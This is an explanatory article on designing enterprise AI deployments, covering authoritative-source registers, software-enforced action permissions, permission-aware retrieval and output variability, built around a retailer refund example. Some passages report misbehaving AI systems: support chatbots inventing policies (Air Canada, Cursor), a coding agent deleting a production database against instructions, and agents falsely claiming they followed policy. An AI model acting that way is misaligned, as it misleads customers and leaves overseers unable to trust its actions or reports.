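# Designing AI deployments with explicit sources of truth, action-specific permissions and versioned behaviour

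## The parts of an enterprise AI system and where its behaviour comes from

An enterprise AI deployment is a language model together with the instructions, data, tools, permissions and software through which an organisation uses it. Companies use them to answer customers, look things up for staff, update records and sometimes move money. The model usually comes from an outside provider, but the organisation chooses most of the rest, including which documents the system relies on, which operations it can carry out, and when any of this changes.

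Designers of these systems work with a few controls. A source of truth is the document or record that the organisation has named as authoritative for a given question. An action permission is a rule, enforced outside the model, that determines whether a particular operation may run. Versioned behaviour means that people change the system only on purpose and record each change. Little of this is new, since computer security has long relied on access rules and software teams have long numbered their releases. The model is the difficult part, because its output is partly random and it may not follow instructions written in ordinary language.

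### The parts

A large language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. A small program called the decoder picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again. This loop produces both an apology to a customer and an instruction to pay one.

The harness is the software around the model that assembles its input, runs its tool calls and manages its memory. Each input contains the system prompt, which holds the deployment's standing instructions, followed by the conversation so far. Often it also contains documents or records found before the model answers, a step called retrieval. Without retrieval or a line in the system prompt, the model has no access to the company's current policy.

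A tool call is a structured request by the model to run a function, such as looking up an order. The model only writes the request; the harness runs the function and puts the result into the model's next input. An agent is an AI system that chooses steps and carries them out through tool calls. The harness presents credentials, which are keys or passwords that identify it to other systems, to reach the order database or the payment provider. Logs record the inputs, retrieved documents, tool calls and results so that someone can later reconstruct what happened.

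*The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026), a tutorial that uses a support agent as its running example, represents the state of an agent at round r as S_r = (G, C_r, M_r, Tools_r, E_r). These elements are the user's goal, the conversation, the memory or retrieved material, the available tools, and the environment, which includes the order database and the clock. The model produces an output from this state, the harness parses the output into an action, the environment returns an observation, and the observation becomes part of the next state. Behaviour depends on every element, so replacing a document in M or a function in Tools may change how the system acts even if the model stays the same.

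### A refund request from message to payment

A hypothetical retailer has a support assistant that answers refund questions and can issue refunds. A customer asks for a refund on a $180 order that arrived 41 days ago. The current policy allows refunds within 30 days of delivery, but an old help page that is still online gives the limit as 60 days. A confidential note for support staff sets out when they may make exceptions. The assistant should decline the refund or pass the case to a member of staff.

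The harness receives the message and searches the company's documents for passages about refunds. The search can return the current policy, the old help page and the staff note, since all three discuss refunds. If the old page reaches the model's input, the model may answer that 41 days is within the limit, and even cite the page. If the staff note reaches the input, the model may quote it to the customer. *CAGE-1* (Sure, 2026), an independent report that argues from examples rather than experiments, describes the first problem in personnel work, where an agent retrieves an outdated leave policy. The report adds that a bad action based on outdated material is a greater risk than a bad answer.

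Next the model writes a tool call to look up the order, and the harness runs it. The result gives the price and the delivery date. The model may instead skip the lookup and rely on whatever date the customer gives. Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026) list acting on an unverified customer claim among the policy violations they study in *Reason Less, Verify More*.

With the documents and the order record in its input, the model produces either a reply or another tool call, such as a $180 refund for this order. The call is only text, and no money moves until the harness passes it to the payment provider. The design may first hold it as a staged action, a fully specified refund that waits until someone commits or discards it. If the refund function checks only that the order exists and that the amount is a valid number, the retailer pays a refund that nobody authorised. *Towards a Science of AI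 Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reports errors of this kind in tests of 15 models on two benchmarks. On one of them, a customer-service simulation called τ-bench, wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation, although the newest models broke the rules far less often than older ones.

The assistant then replies to the customer, but its reply is poor evidence that the payment was proper. *HANDBOOK.md* (Panavas, Minus and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of office tasks under long company policies, found that nearly every failed run ended with the agent confidently stating that it had followed the policy. An investigator therefore needs the log of the tool calls and their results.

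Suppose all of this goes well in September and the assistant declines. In October, a customer in the same situation gets $180. The cause may be a change made in between that nobody intended to affect refund policy: the provider released a new model under the same name, a colleague reworded the system prompt, or an update to the search software moved the old page up the ranking.

Four design requirements follow. For each question that matters, the retailer has to state which document or record settles it and who may see that source. It has to set permissions separately for each type of action, because looking up an order and paying out $180 carry very different risks, even though the same assistant requests both. It should change the deployment's behaviour only on purpose, which requires a release manifest, a record of the exact version of every component that affects that behaviour. Because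 some unintended changes will still get through, somebody also has to monitor the running system for drift, a change in behaviour over time that nobody decided on.

### Rules in the prompt and rules in the software

The retailer can state its 30-day limit in the system prompt, telling the assistant never to refund an order delivered more than 30 days ago. Alternatively, it can program the refund function to read the delivery date from the order database and reject the call if the date is too old. The prompt makes a wrongful refund less likely, while the software check makes it impossible whatever the model writes, provided that the check is correct and every refund passes through it.

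In the documentation for Claude Code, its coding agent, Anthropic distinguishes permission rules, which the software enforces, from prompt instructions, which influence what the model attempts but not what the software allows. It describes files of standing instructions as "context, not enforced configuration". *From Alignment to Access Control* (Baracaldo, 2026) distinguishes soft enforcement, which relies on a model and so carries no guarantee, from hard enforcement, which is deterministic. It calls a rule that exists only as a request to the model "Pretty Please" enforcement, and its cautionary example is a coding agent that deleted a production database after clear instructions to change nothing. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) applies the argument to training. A model trained never to do something will refrain with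 some probability, which depends on the input and the context. If it correctly refuses 99% of unauthorised requests, an attacker can search for the remaining 1%.

How often prompt rules fail depends heavily on the rule. Panavas and colleagues gave agents 65 tasks, each with its own handbook of 20 to 124 pages, and graded the results by program. The best of thirty model configurations passed 36.2% of trials in July 2026. That figure overstates the problem for a retailer with a one-sentence limit, because a trial failed if the agent missed a single criterion, and trials averaged about thirteen. Allowing one miss roughly doubled the leading scores. In one failed trial, the handbook required a manager's approval for items over $5,000. The agent found that an approval for $7,500 came from the account of the junior analyst who had incurred the expense. It had retrieved every fact it needed, but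 it mistook the analyst for the Finance Controller and cleared the item. A retailer's assistant could similarly look up an order, see that it was delivered 41 days ago, and still pay the refund.

Agents don't always follow shorter policies either. In one scenario from *Progressive Skill Discovery as Access Control for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026), a customer declined a free extension after a service outage and asked for a refund. The written policy required the agent to offer a service credit first, but agents of three different designs did this in only 20, 14 and 20 of 30 trials. *Preference Is Not Permission* (2026) tested shopping agents. Adding a purchase policy to the system prompt made every model safer, but some unauthorised purchases remained, mostly with the models that had performed worst without the policy.

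Reddy and colleagues compared the two kinds of rule directly. They used the airline part of τ²-bench, a successor to τ-bench, in which a booking tool carries out any well-formed request even when the written policy forbids it. With GPT-4o mini, a small, older model, 78% of the failures left the database wrong without any error message. They then added four gates, small programs that read the proposed tool call and the current database before anything runs, and either allow the call or reject it with a reason. Success rose from 29.6% to 42.0% of trials, and a repetition with fresh random seeds gave almost the same gain. With the stronger GPT-5.2, success rose from 61.2% to 71.6%. They did not replicate this second result and describe it as suggestive.

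One gate, which checked eligibility for cancellation, produced nearly all of the improvement and was right all 161 times it fired. Another was right only 5% of the time, which in a shop would mean turning away customers with valid claims. On tasks where a gate fired, the agents still succeeded in only a third of trials, because an agent can fail to recover after a rejection. The gates added little where the tools already checked their own preconditions. They also let a call through if they crashed, a choice that a retailer guarding payments would probably reverse. Speed is hardly an objection, because the median check in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) took under a millisecond.

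Hard enforcement works only for rules that a program can decide from the call and the records, such as "No refund after 30 days". It cannot cover rules about manner, such as "Do not be overly agreeable". *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (2026), an audit of a deployed conversation agent, found that the agent kept to a two-sentence cap in 72% of replies in one study, while none of the rules about its manner held. Rules about the course of a conversation, such as requiring the customer's agreement before the agent acts, fall between these two kinds. *PolicyGuard* (2026) assigns them to a second model that checks the first, and reliability on the airline tasks improved by 6 to 12 percentage points. This checker sits outside the agent's prompt, but its enforcement is still soft because it is a model. The retailer's payment limit belongs in the refund function, and the prompt should repeat it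 so that the assistant can explain the refusal instead of proposing refunds that the software will reject.

### Why identical requests can get different answers

Part of the variation is deliberate. Hydari and Iqbal give a toy case in which a support agent's next token selects one of four actions. The model assigns each a raw score z, here 2.5 for looking up the order, 1.35 for escalating, 1.0 for asking a question and −1.0 for denying the request. The probability of action i is

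p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T),

where T, the temperature, is a setting. At T = 1 the probabilities are about 64%, 20%, 14% and 2%. A decoder that draws at random from them will skip the lookup in more than a third of runs. At T = 0.5 the lookup rises to 87%. At "temperature zero" the decoder always takes the highest-scoring token, and the random draw disappears.

Identical requests can still produce different answers. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, by the AI company Thinking Machines, attributes this to rounding and changing batch sizes. Computers store decimals to limited precision, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits. A provider's server processes many customers' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects the order of addition. Batch size varies with traffic, which no single customer can see or control. When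 two tokens have nearly equal scores, the rounding difference can reverse their ranking, and everything after that token may change. In the experiments in *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026), each request ran alone, but answers still differed depending on whether the server reused cached work from earlier text. Engineers can remove some of these effects on servers they run themselves, but not through a provider's interface. No decoder setting can prevent differences caused by changes to the order database or the help pages.

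For agents, this affects outcomes as well as wording. In the trials by Reddy and colleagues, at temperature zero and without gates, the agent succeeded in 29.6% of runs but solved just 8% of tasks in all five attempts. Rabanser and colleagues measure consistency as the average over tasks of (2p − 1)², where p is the share of successful runs. A task scores 1 if all five runs succeed and 0.36 if four do. It also scores 1 if all five fail, so an assistant that wrongly pays every late refund would score as perfectly consistent. Consistency was low across all 15 models, including recent ones.

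"The same behaviour" therefore has to mean the same distribution of outputs, not the same text each time. For each kind of request, the outcomes the organisation cares about must keep the same probabilities. For the retailer, these outcomes are refund, refusal and handover to staff, and the phrasing of a refusal can vary freely. One changed answer in October does not prove that the system has changed, and one correct answer is even weaker evidence that it has no fault. If an assistant wrongly pays the 41-day refund in 2% of runs, a single test will miss the fault 98% of the time, and twenty tests will all miss it about two times in three.

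## Deciding which documents and records count as authoritative

A tester can mark the assistant's $180 refund as wrong only if the retailer has already decided which refund rule is right. The retailer can record these decisions in a register of sources, a table that lists the source of truth for each kind of question, the person responsible for it and the dates it applies. Without a register, the assistant's answer depends on which passage the search software ranks first, or on what the model makes up when the search finds nothing useful. Air Canada and the software company Anysphere have both had to answer publicly for rules their support chatbots got wrong.

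### Air Canada and Cursor

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, and Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight to Toronto. According to *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, the airline's chatbot told Moffatt that customers could claim a reduced bereavement fare after travelling, within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The reply linked to another page on the site, where the airline stated that it did not accept such claims after travel. Moffatt bought two one-way tickets for a total of $1,630.36 and applied for the reduction six days after the chat, but the airline refused.

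An Air Canada representative admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and said the airline had noted the problem so it could update the chatbot. Air Canada nevertheless argued before the tribunal that it was not liable for what a chatbot told customers, and that Moffatt could have found the correct rule elsewhere on the site. The tribunal rejected both arguments. It held the company responsible for everything on its website, and noted that Air Canada had not explained why customers should trust one page over the chatbot or check one part of the site against another. It ordered the airline to pay $812.02, including $650.88 in damages. Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how the chatbot worked, so it is unclear whether the 90-day rule came from an old document or from the model itself.

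This is one small-claims decision, and Air Canada argued its case badly, relying on contract terms it hadn't submitted. But *The Bot Gave Away the Store*, a legal essay, argues for similar liability on different grounds. It proposes that courts hold businesses to their chatbots' promises under apparent authority, an established principle about when a business must honour what its agents say. The tribunal's reasoning could also hurt the retailer when its assistant is right. The 60-day promise is still on the old help page, and a customer who bought something because of it could argue as Moffatt did. Naming the 30-day policy as authoritative determines what the assistant should say, but somebody still has to correct or remove the help page.

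In April 2025, users of Cursor, Anysphere's AI coding assistant, found that the software logged them out when they switched devices. The technology site eWeek reports that one of them wrote to customer support and got an email from "Sam", which described "one device per subscription as a core security feature". No such policy existed, and Sam was an AI system. Users threatened to cancel, and *A customer support AI went rogue* (Goldman, 2025) describes reports that some did. Michael Truell, a co-founder, wrote on Reddit that a "front-line AI support bot" had given an incorrect response. He later attributed the logouts to a security update. The company apologised, refunded affected users and began to label support replies written by AI.

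A label warns the reader but doesn't prevent the system from inventing another rule. The company kept using automated support. Nolan (2025), in *Cursor developed an internal AI help desk*, reports that by December an internal AI system was handling 80% of the company's employees' support tickets.

Air Canada's chatbot contradicted a correct page, so a register needs an order of precedence for such conflicts. Anysphere had no rule about devices, and the right reply was that support did not yet know why the logouts were happening. For cases like that, where no source has the answer, the register needs an instruction to hand over.

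### What the register contains

For the retailer, a few rows might look like this:

| Question | Authoritative source | Owner | When it applies | If something else disagrees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How long after delivery can a customer claim a refund? | Refund policy, section 2: 30 days | Head of customer service | Orders placed from 1 March 2026; next review 1 March 2027 | Overrides help pages, marketing emails and earlier chat replies |
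| The same, for older orders | Previous refund policy, section 2: 60 days | Head of customer service | Orders placed before 1 March 2026; expired 31 May 2026 | As above |
| When did this order arrive? | Delivery date in the order database | Logistics manager | Live lookup at each request | Overrides the customer's account; staff handle disputes |
| Can the retailer make an exception? | Staff note on exceptions | Head of customer service | From 1 March 2026 | Staff decide |

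The owner is a named person who confirms the row at each review and removes it when it no longer applies. The old help page probably stayed online because nobody had that job. Each row also needs a rule for what happens when its review date passes. If the head of customer service misses the review in March 2027, the 30-day limit is still company policy, so the assistant can keep using it while the software sends reminders. A row for a holiday promotion should expire on its last day.

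The dates in the fourth column show when each document is valid, not when it was written or last edited. They also have to specify which event determines the policy that applies, such as the order or the request. A customer who ordered in February 2026 may still be entitled to 60 days under the previous policy, even if they make the request in April, after the new policy took effect.

Models are bad at working out for themselves whether a document still applies. *Stale-Document Poisoning* (Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger, 2026) tested four open models on 50 real recommendations that official sources had later withdrawn or replaced. Each model saw the same old document twice, once with a current date on which it was still valid and once with a date after its replacement. The models barely changed their answers. When the prompt also gave the date the old recommendation stopped applying, Qwen2.5-72B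 switched to the new answer in all 50 cases. Llama-3.1-70B switched in 47 cases when the date was given in prose and in all 50 when it was in a small table. Smaller models improved less. The models chose between two given answers, which is easier than a real conversation, but the remedy takes little work. The harness can copy "applies to orders placed from 1 March 2026" from the register and put it beside the policy text.

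Preferring the newest document can settle a conflict wrongly, because correcting a spelling mistake in the old help page would make it the newest. Ahmed and colleagues also tested a ranking method that favoured recent documents. When the dates were accurate, the share of correct answers overturned by outdated documents fell by 4.6 to 10 percentage points. The gain was small without dates, and wrong dates could push outdated documents up the ranking.

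A better order of precedence starts with the kind of document, so an approved policy overrides a help page even if the help page is newer. Between two approved policies, the one that is valid for this order applies. If both are valid and they disagree, the assistant should use neither, pass the case to staff and alert both owners. Sure makes a similar design proposal, without an experiment to support it, in which agents stop or escalate when sources conflict and the system records the policy's identifier and version, how fresh the evidence was, and the conflict itself. Two further columns in the register list who may read each source, for access control, and the register's own version number, for change management.

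### Facts, calculations and interpretation

Suppose the refund policy reads "Customers may return unused goods within 30 days of delivery." To apply this sentence, the system needs a fact, a calculation and a judgment, and each requires a different component.

The delivery date is specific to one order, so it belongs in a database. The assistant should look it up each time, because a document index or the model's memory of an earlier conversation may be out of date. Here the delivery date in the database is 10 August 2026, and the customer writes on 20 September.

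A short program calculates the number of days by subtracting the first date from the second. It gets 41, compares that with 30 and returns "outside the limit". A language model usually gets this subtraction right too, but the program always does. To write the program, the retailer also has to settle details that the policy leaves open, such as whether the day of delivery counts as day zero and whose time zone applies to a message sent just before midnight. These details don't affect an order that is 41 days old, but they decide the outcome for a customer who writes on the evening of the thirtieth day.

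Deciding whether goods are "unused" takes judgment about wording and circumstances. For example, comparing dates won't settle whether shoes a customer tried on once indoors are unused. The model can read the policy's definition and suggest an answer, and unclear cases can go to staff.

IBM's *Why risk should determine your AI architecture*, a consultancy article, advises organisations to know which components are deterministic and to control each according to its risk.

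The limit of 30 should be stored in only one place. If the policy text states it and a programmer also types it into the refund function, someone may later change only one of them. The assistant would then refuse refunds that the software would pay, or promise refunds that the software rejects. The register can store the number in its own field, where the refund function, the program that counts the days and the assistant can all read it.

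### From the question to the answer

When the customer asks for the refund, the system must first match the question to a row of the register. A model can do this, but it can make mistakes. "Can I send this back?" may come from someone who changed their mind or from someone whose toaster caught fire, and different rules apply. The assistant should ask the customer for more detail if two rows fit, and pass the question to a person if none does. An assistant that followed this rule at Anysphere would have found no entry on device limits and passed the email to a person.

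Next the harness discards every document that the register does not list for this question and this order date. Only then does it search. The order matters because ordinary search can't tell the two policies apart. Search software of this type converts each text into a vector, a long list of numbers that represents its meaning, and scores a document d against a question q by the cosine of the angle between their vectors:

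cos(q, d) = (q · d) / (|q| |d|).

Two versions of a policy that differ in a single number have almost the same vector and therefore almost the same retrieval score. *Self-Aware Vector Embeddings for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) gives the example of a policy amended from 30 days to 60. *VersionRAG* (2025) describes the same problem in software manuals, where a question about version 15.14.0 of the programming platform Node.js also retrieves passages from versions 14 and 16 that describe the same function differently. VersionRAG stores the relations between versions and sends each question to the right one. *Self-Aware Vector Embeddings for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* reports that this raised accuracy from 58% to 90% on a test set of such questions.

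The filter has to be part of the software, especially if the agent can browse the web. *FrontierFinance* (2026), a benchmark for agents that do financial research, traced where each web address came from. Of the pages Claude Fable 5 tried to read, 26.7% were on sites that had not appeared in its earlier search results, so the model had supplied them from its training. For most other models, the share was below 5%. These addresses failed more often than those found by searching, partly because some did not exist. Many of the sites were respectable, such as the US securities regulator's, but an organisation that has chosen its sources would want the harness to block any address outside the list.

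The model's input now contains section 2 of the current policy with its validity dates, the order record, and the day count, but not the old help page. The system prompt requires the model to answer only from this material, cite a source for each statement, and say so if the material doesn't answer the question. Suppose the model drafts this reply: "Your order arrived on 10 August, which is 41 days ago. We accept refunds within 30 days of delivery, so I can't refund this order. I can offer you store credit instead."

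Before the customer sees the draft, a checker splits it into claims and compares each with its cited source. A program can confirm the date, the 41 days and the 30-day limit by exact comparison. For looser wording, a second model judges whether the claim must be true if the passage is true (entailment). The sentence about store credit fails because nothing in the input mentions store credit. The harness can delete that sentence or ask the model for a new draft. If a claim that the answer depends on fails again, the case goes to staff.

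This check establishes only that the reply matches its source, so it would also pass an answer that correctly cited the old help page.

### How closely models keep to their documents

Even when retrieval gives the model the right text, the model may still answer from its training or add claims of its own. Recent experiments suggest that current models seldom contradict a clear statement in the text they are given, and more often add claims that the text doesn't support.

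*Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) tested five models on 450 factual questions, most of them about films and other creative works. Each question came with one false sentence, such as a wrong director for a film. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave the false answer 99.1% of the time, GPT-5.5 98.4% and Gemini 2.5 Flash 97.6%. Llama 4 Maverick gave it less often, but still 72% of the time even on well-known facts. In a second test with 100 of the questions, the models were told to answer based "ONLY" on the document, and all five almost always did. When they were told to use their own knowledge instead, with the same sentence still visible, GPT-5.5 gave the false answer in 6% of cases and DeepSeek V3 in 71%.

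GPT-5.5 accepted the false sentence less often, 84% of the time, when it had given its own answer earlier in the conversation. This is a reason for the retailer to retrieve the policy before the assistant's first reply about refunds. The study has a single author and uses one-sentence documents, so its percentages may not apply to long company policies.

Such obedience is useful when the document is right but harmful when it is out of date. Ahmed and colleagues measured this harm using 317 reversals of official guidance in medicine, law, software and platform rules. They gave each model outdated documents only for questions it had answered correctly without any document. With no instruction about how to use the document, a Llama model changed to a wrong answer 30% of the time and a Qwen model 37%. With an instruction to follow the document over prior knowledge, the rates rose to 66% and 75%.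 In a separate test, GPT-5.5 no longer gave the right answer to 74 of the 83 medical questions it had answered correctly unaided. Models sometimes identified a document as outdated and followed it anyway. They followed up-to-date documents in 97–100% of trials.

An instruction to use only the supplied documents therefore reduces errors from the model's own knowledge but makes errors from old documents more likely. For public medical guidance, the model's knowledge may be a useful check on an old document. But a model is unlikely to have learned a retailer's refund limit in training, and if it has, it may have learned the 60-day version. The retailer should therefore keep the instruction and rely on the register to exclude old documents.

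Unsupported additions are harder to prevent. Michaels and Johnson (2026), in *DS@GT ARC at LongEval*, asked models to answer 47 scientific questions, each with ten papers, some of them irrelevant. Another model split every answer into claims and judged whether the cited papers supported them. The cited papers supported only 41.7% of GPT-5.5's claims and 52.8% of Claude Opus 4.7's. Yet 90% of GPT-5.5's citations and all of Opus's went to papers that the organisers had marked as relevant, so a reader who checked only whether the cited papers were on the right topic would have found almost nothing wrong.

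A smaller model, Gemma-4-31B, scored 74.1% on the same measure, but the comparison isn't fair because Gemma received selected passages, while the two larger models received the full text of all ten papers. The prompts also asked for a synthesis and didn't require the models to stay close to the papers' wording. Only one model judged the claims, and nobody had calibrated it against human readers. The study's conclusion that the larger models wrote mostly from training knowledge is plausible, but a low score alone doesn't show where a claim came from. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) points out that a model may also answer from training and then attach a document that happens to agree, so even a correctly cited document may not have influenced the answer.

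Faithfulness scores depend heavily on how they are measured. *Benchmarking Retrieval Strategies for Biomedical Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) used a strict prompt that told the model to use only the retrieved passages and to flag insufficient evidence, and reported faithfulness of about 0.90 for every search method. Its measure penalised only claims that contradicted the passages, whereas Michaels and Johnson also penalised claims that the passages failed to support, so its scores do not necessarily conflict with the result for GPT-5.5. When the biomedical study supplied no passages at all, faithfulness rose to 0.978, because there was nothing to contradict. *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026) found that short answers scored better on faithfulness than long ones, but that the difference reversed once the analysis controlled for length.

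The retailer should use the stricter measure, because an offer of store credit doesn't contradict the refund policy, just as Sam's device limit didn't contradict any policy at Anysphere. *The Knowledge Layer Model (KLM)* (2026) adds a failure that neither measure detects, in which an answer cites evidence that nobody can reconstruct later. If the retailer edits its policy page in place, a link cited in September may lead to different text in October. The log therefore needs to keep the cited passage as well as the link.

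### Does a narrow list make the assistant refuse too often?

An assistant that answers only from a short list of sources will sometimes refuse questions it could have answered correctly. This annoys customers, and handing each one to a person takes staff time. A retailer could reasonably prefer an assistant that is helpful and occasionally wrong.

Michaels and Johnson measured this trade-off on a small scale by adding two controls to the system built on Gemma. The first dropped passages that scored low for relevance before the model wrote its answer, and the second checked the finished answer and removed citations that did not support their claims. If the remaining passages did not contain the answer, the system abstained. The share of claims supported by the cited papers rose from 74.1% to 75.8%, while the score for answer relevance fell from 0.531 to 0.476. Coverage of the key facts the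 organisers expected fell from 21.0% to 15.2%. In this test the controls removed a lot of content for little gain in citation support, although neither that gain nor the loss of relevance was statistically significant over 47 questions.

This is some evidence for the objection, but the system used a different kind of filter. It discarded passages that a small model scored as low in relevance, and such a model can discard the passage that holds the answer. A register excludes a document because somebody has decided that it does not settle the question. If the 30-day policy is in the register, excluding the 60-day page loses no correct answer about current orders. The relevance score also counts every refusal as a failure, even when the refusal was right.

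Gaps in a register cause needless refusals, but they are fairly easy to find. If the harness logs the reason for each handover, the retailer can see that, for example, 200 customers asked last month about returning gifts and the register had no row for it. Someone can then add the missing rule. Loosening the filter instead would let the assistant improvise answers to those questions.

How cautious the assistant should be also depends on the question. Suppose a wrong answer costs the retailer L, a handover costs h, and the assistant's answers to a certain kind of question are wrong with probability q. Answering costs qL on average, so handing over is cheaper whenever

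q > h / L.

If a wrong refund costs $180 and a handover costs $6, the assistant should hand over when it is wrong more than one time in thirty. A wrong answer about opening hours might cost the retailer only $10 in goodwill, so a handover would pay off only if the assistant were wrong more than 60% of the time, though few companies would accept that many errors. These costs are invented, and a company has to estimate the real error rate by checking past answers of the same kind, because a model's stated confidence is a poor substitute.

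The retailer can test for both types of error before customers encounter them. *Thomson* (2026), a report on the continued training of language models, describes an existing test set, FaithEval, with a suitable format. In 2,400 of its items, the supplied text is relevant but lacks the detail needed, so the correct answer is "unknown". In another 1,500, the documents contradict each other, and the model has to report the conflict without picking a side. The retailer could build the same two sets by removing the refund policy from the assistant's input for one and supplying two conflicting policies for the other. It would also need a set of ordinary questions that the register does cover, because an assistant that hands over every case would get full marks on the first two sets.

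## Limiting retrieval to what each user may see

The retailer's register lists the staff note as the source on refund exceptions, but customers must not read it. The harness therefore also needs a filter based on who is asking. Most document systems already store the necessary information in access-control lists, which specify the people and groups allowed to open each document. Keeping the note out of the model's input prevents the model from quoting it, whereas an instruction to keep the note confidential would be only soft enforcement.

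### From the document's list to the model's input

When someone asks a question, search software searches an index, which holds a copy of each passage and its vector, instead of opening the company's documents. The index does not include each document's access-control list unless someone builds the software to copy it too. *Propagating SharePoint Document Permissions to AI Search and RAG Pipelines* (Microsoft, 2026) describes a project that copied these lists from SharePoint, Microsoft's system for storing and sharing documents.

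In that project, a program reads each document together with its permissions. A SharePoint file often inherits permissions from its folder, and the folder from its site, so the program has to work out who can open the file. It stores the result in the index as lists of users and groups, using permanent identifiers because names and email addresses change. The program can read only the sites an administrator has given it access to, which limits the damage if an attacker takes it over.

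The index usually splits documents into passages, and each passage needs its own copy of the access lists. Microsoft says that in its search service, Azure AI Search, a passage without these lists never reaches the people entitled to see it. Missing sensitivity labels (tags such as "confidential") are more dangerous, because Microsoft warns that the service does not filter passages without them.

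Next, the harness must identify the requester from the sign-in and not from the conversation, where a customer could falsely claim to work in support. It then sends proof of that identity with the search. Microsoft's *Query-time ACL and RBAC enforcement in Azure AI Search* shows why the software also needs a safe response when this proof is missing. Two preview versions of the service returned every document if the calling application had a valid key but sent no user identity. Since November 2025, the service has withheld protected documents in that case. If it cannot evaluate the permissions, it returns an error.

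Let U_d and G_d be the users and groups on the list of document d, and let G_u be the groups that user u belongs to. The user may see the document if

u ∈ U_d or G_u ∩ G_d ≠ ∅,

that is, if the list names the user or at least one of the user's groups. The retailer's customers form one group, which is on the list for the refund policy but not on the list for the staff note. The search ranks only the passages that pass both this test and the register's filter, and the harness gives the best few to the model. AWS's *Document-level access controls* describes a similar design for Amazon's service, which also works out membership of groups within groups.

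Order records need a finer rule, because customers may see only their own orders. The lookup function should therefore take the customer number from the sign-in and ignore any number the model supplies.

### Filtering before or after the search

Software can also search everything first and remove forbidden passages afterwards. This can leave too few results. Suppose a customer asks, "Can you make an exception for a late return?", and the harness requests three passages. The six most similar passages in the index are:

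| Rank | Passage | Similarity | Who may read it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Staff note on exceptions, first part | 0.91 | Support staff |
| 2 | Staff note on exceptions, second part | 0.89 | Support staff |
| 3 | Training guide for support staff | 0.87 | Support staff |
| 4 | Refund policy, section 2 | 0.84 | Everyone |
| 5 | Refund policy, section on faulty goods | 0.79 | Everyone |
| 6 | Page on return postage | 0.71 | Everyone |

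Late filtering retrieves the first three passages, removes all of them and returns nothing. Early filtering excludes the staff documents from the start and returns passages 4, 5 and 6. A late filter would have to fetch six passages to get the same result, and nobody knows in advance how many to fetch.

If a user may read a fraction p of the passages, and permission is unrelated to relevance, filtering the top k results after retrieval leaves none with probability (1 − p)^k, which is 59% for p = 10% and k = 5. In practice, restricted documents tend to rank highest for questions about a restricted subject, as in the table, which makes an empty result more likely.

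Microsoft's *Add a filter to a vector query in Azure AI Search* compares three filter settings. Early filtering returns k results, the number requested, whenever that many permitted ones exist. The standard late filter works separately on each part of a divided index and can miss matches. A stricter version, still in preview, finds the best k results across the whole index before filtering, and is the most likely of the three to return nothing. OpenSearch's *Filtering vector search results* also warns that late filtering may return far fewer than k results.

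Early filtering takes longer because the software has to search further to find enough permitted passages. In Microsoft's tests on a million documents, it was about 30% slower than late filtering when more than 30% of the documents passed the filter, and about seven times slower when under 2% did. On 100,000 documents, it was at most about 50% slower. A retailer with a few thousand help pages and policies would hardly notice the delay. Microsoft makes early filtering the default, and suggests searching all the permitted passages exhaustively when very few remain.

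Late filtering inside the search service makes the results less complete but doesn't by itself reveal anything to the user. Filtering in the retailer's own application is riskier, because the forbidden passages have already left the search service, and a programming error or careless logging could expose them. Microsoft lists application-side filtering among the mistakes to avoid.

### Permissions that are out of date

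The index holds a copy of each access-control list, and the copy can become out of date. If the retailer revokes a contractor's access to the support group's documents at noon, the assistant may keep using them to answer the contractor's questions until the next synchronisation.

Microsoft's connectors, which copy material from services such as Salesforce and Confluence into the index used by Microsoft 365 Copilot, had this weakness for years. Microsoft says each copied item carries an access-control list, so that Copilot shows it only to people who can open the original. But connectors updated permissions only during a full crawl, when they reread the whole source. Microsoft explains in its FAQ that the more frequent incremental crawls collected changed documents but did not process permission changes or deletions. By default, most connectors ran a full crawl about once a day, according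 to Microsoft's *Support permission sync missed in incremental crawl* (2025). That roadmap entry announces more frequent, incremental permission updates, with a preview in May 2026 and general release in July, and now marks the feature as launched.

With a daily crawl, a revoked permission would keep working for about 12 hours on average and up to 24, plus the time the crawl takes. Similarly, if the retailer deleted its old help page, the 60-day limit could stay in the index until the next full crawl, though the register would still exclude it.

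More frequent updates don't catch every permission change. Azure AI Search uses a separate program to copy SharePoint documents, and since a May 2026 preview version, each run has picked up permission changes made to individual files. But Microsoft notes that when an administrator changes a folder's permissions, the files that inherit them keep their old permission lists until someone orders a refresh. Administrators usually manage access by folder or site, so this gap could affect many documents at once.

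Microsoft advises setting the update interval by the sensitivity of the content, and triggering an update whenever permissions change. The customer in its project accepted a limited delay. Querying SharePoint directly is stricter, because SharePoint then applies its current permissions. The retailer could also keep its index but check the live permissions of the few passages the search selects, just before they reach the model. This second check blocks users whose access has ended, but it doesn't help a new employee whose permission has not yet reached the index, because the search won't select the passage.

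Old permissions can also persist outside the index. The retailer's log keeps the cited passages, so if everyone in the company could read the log, employees could see passages that the filter hides from them.

### Files that too many people can open

A filter can apply every permission correctly and still show people things they should not see if the permissions are too broad. Suppose a manager at the retailer saved a spreadsheet of salaries on a site that every employee can open. Nobody found it for three years because nobody knew where to look. Then an employee asks the company's internal assistant what team leaders earn, and the assistant immediately finds the spreadsheet and quotes it.

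Security staff call this oversharing. *SearchLeak pushes Copilot permission cleanup up the list*, a short commentary from Collab365 Spaces, notes that overshared files often stayed buried until someone searched for them. Being hard to find had protected these files by accident, and a good search tool removes that protection.

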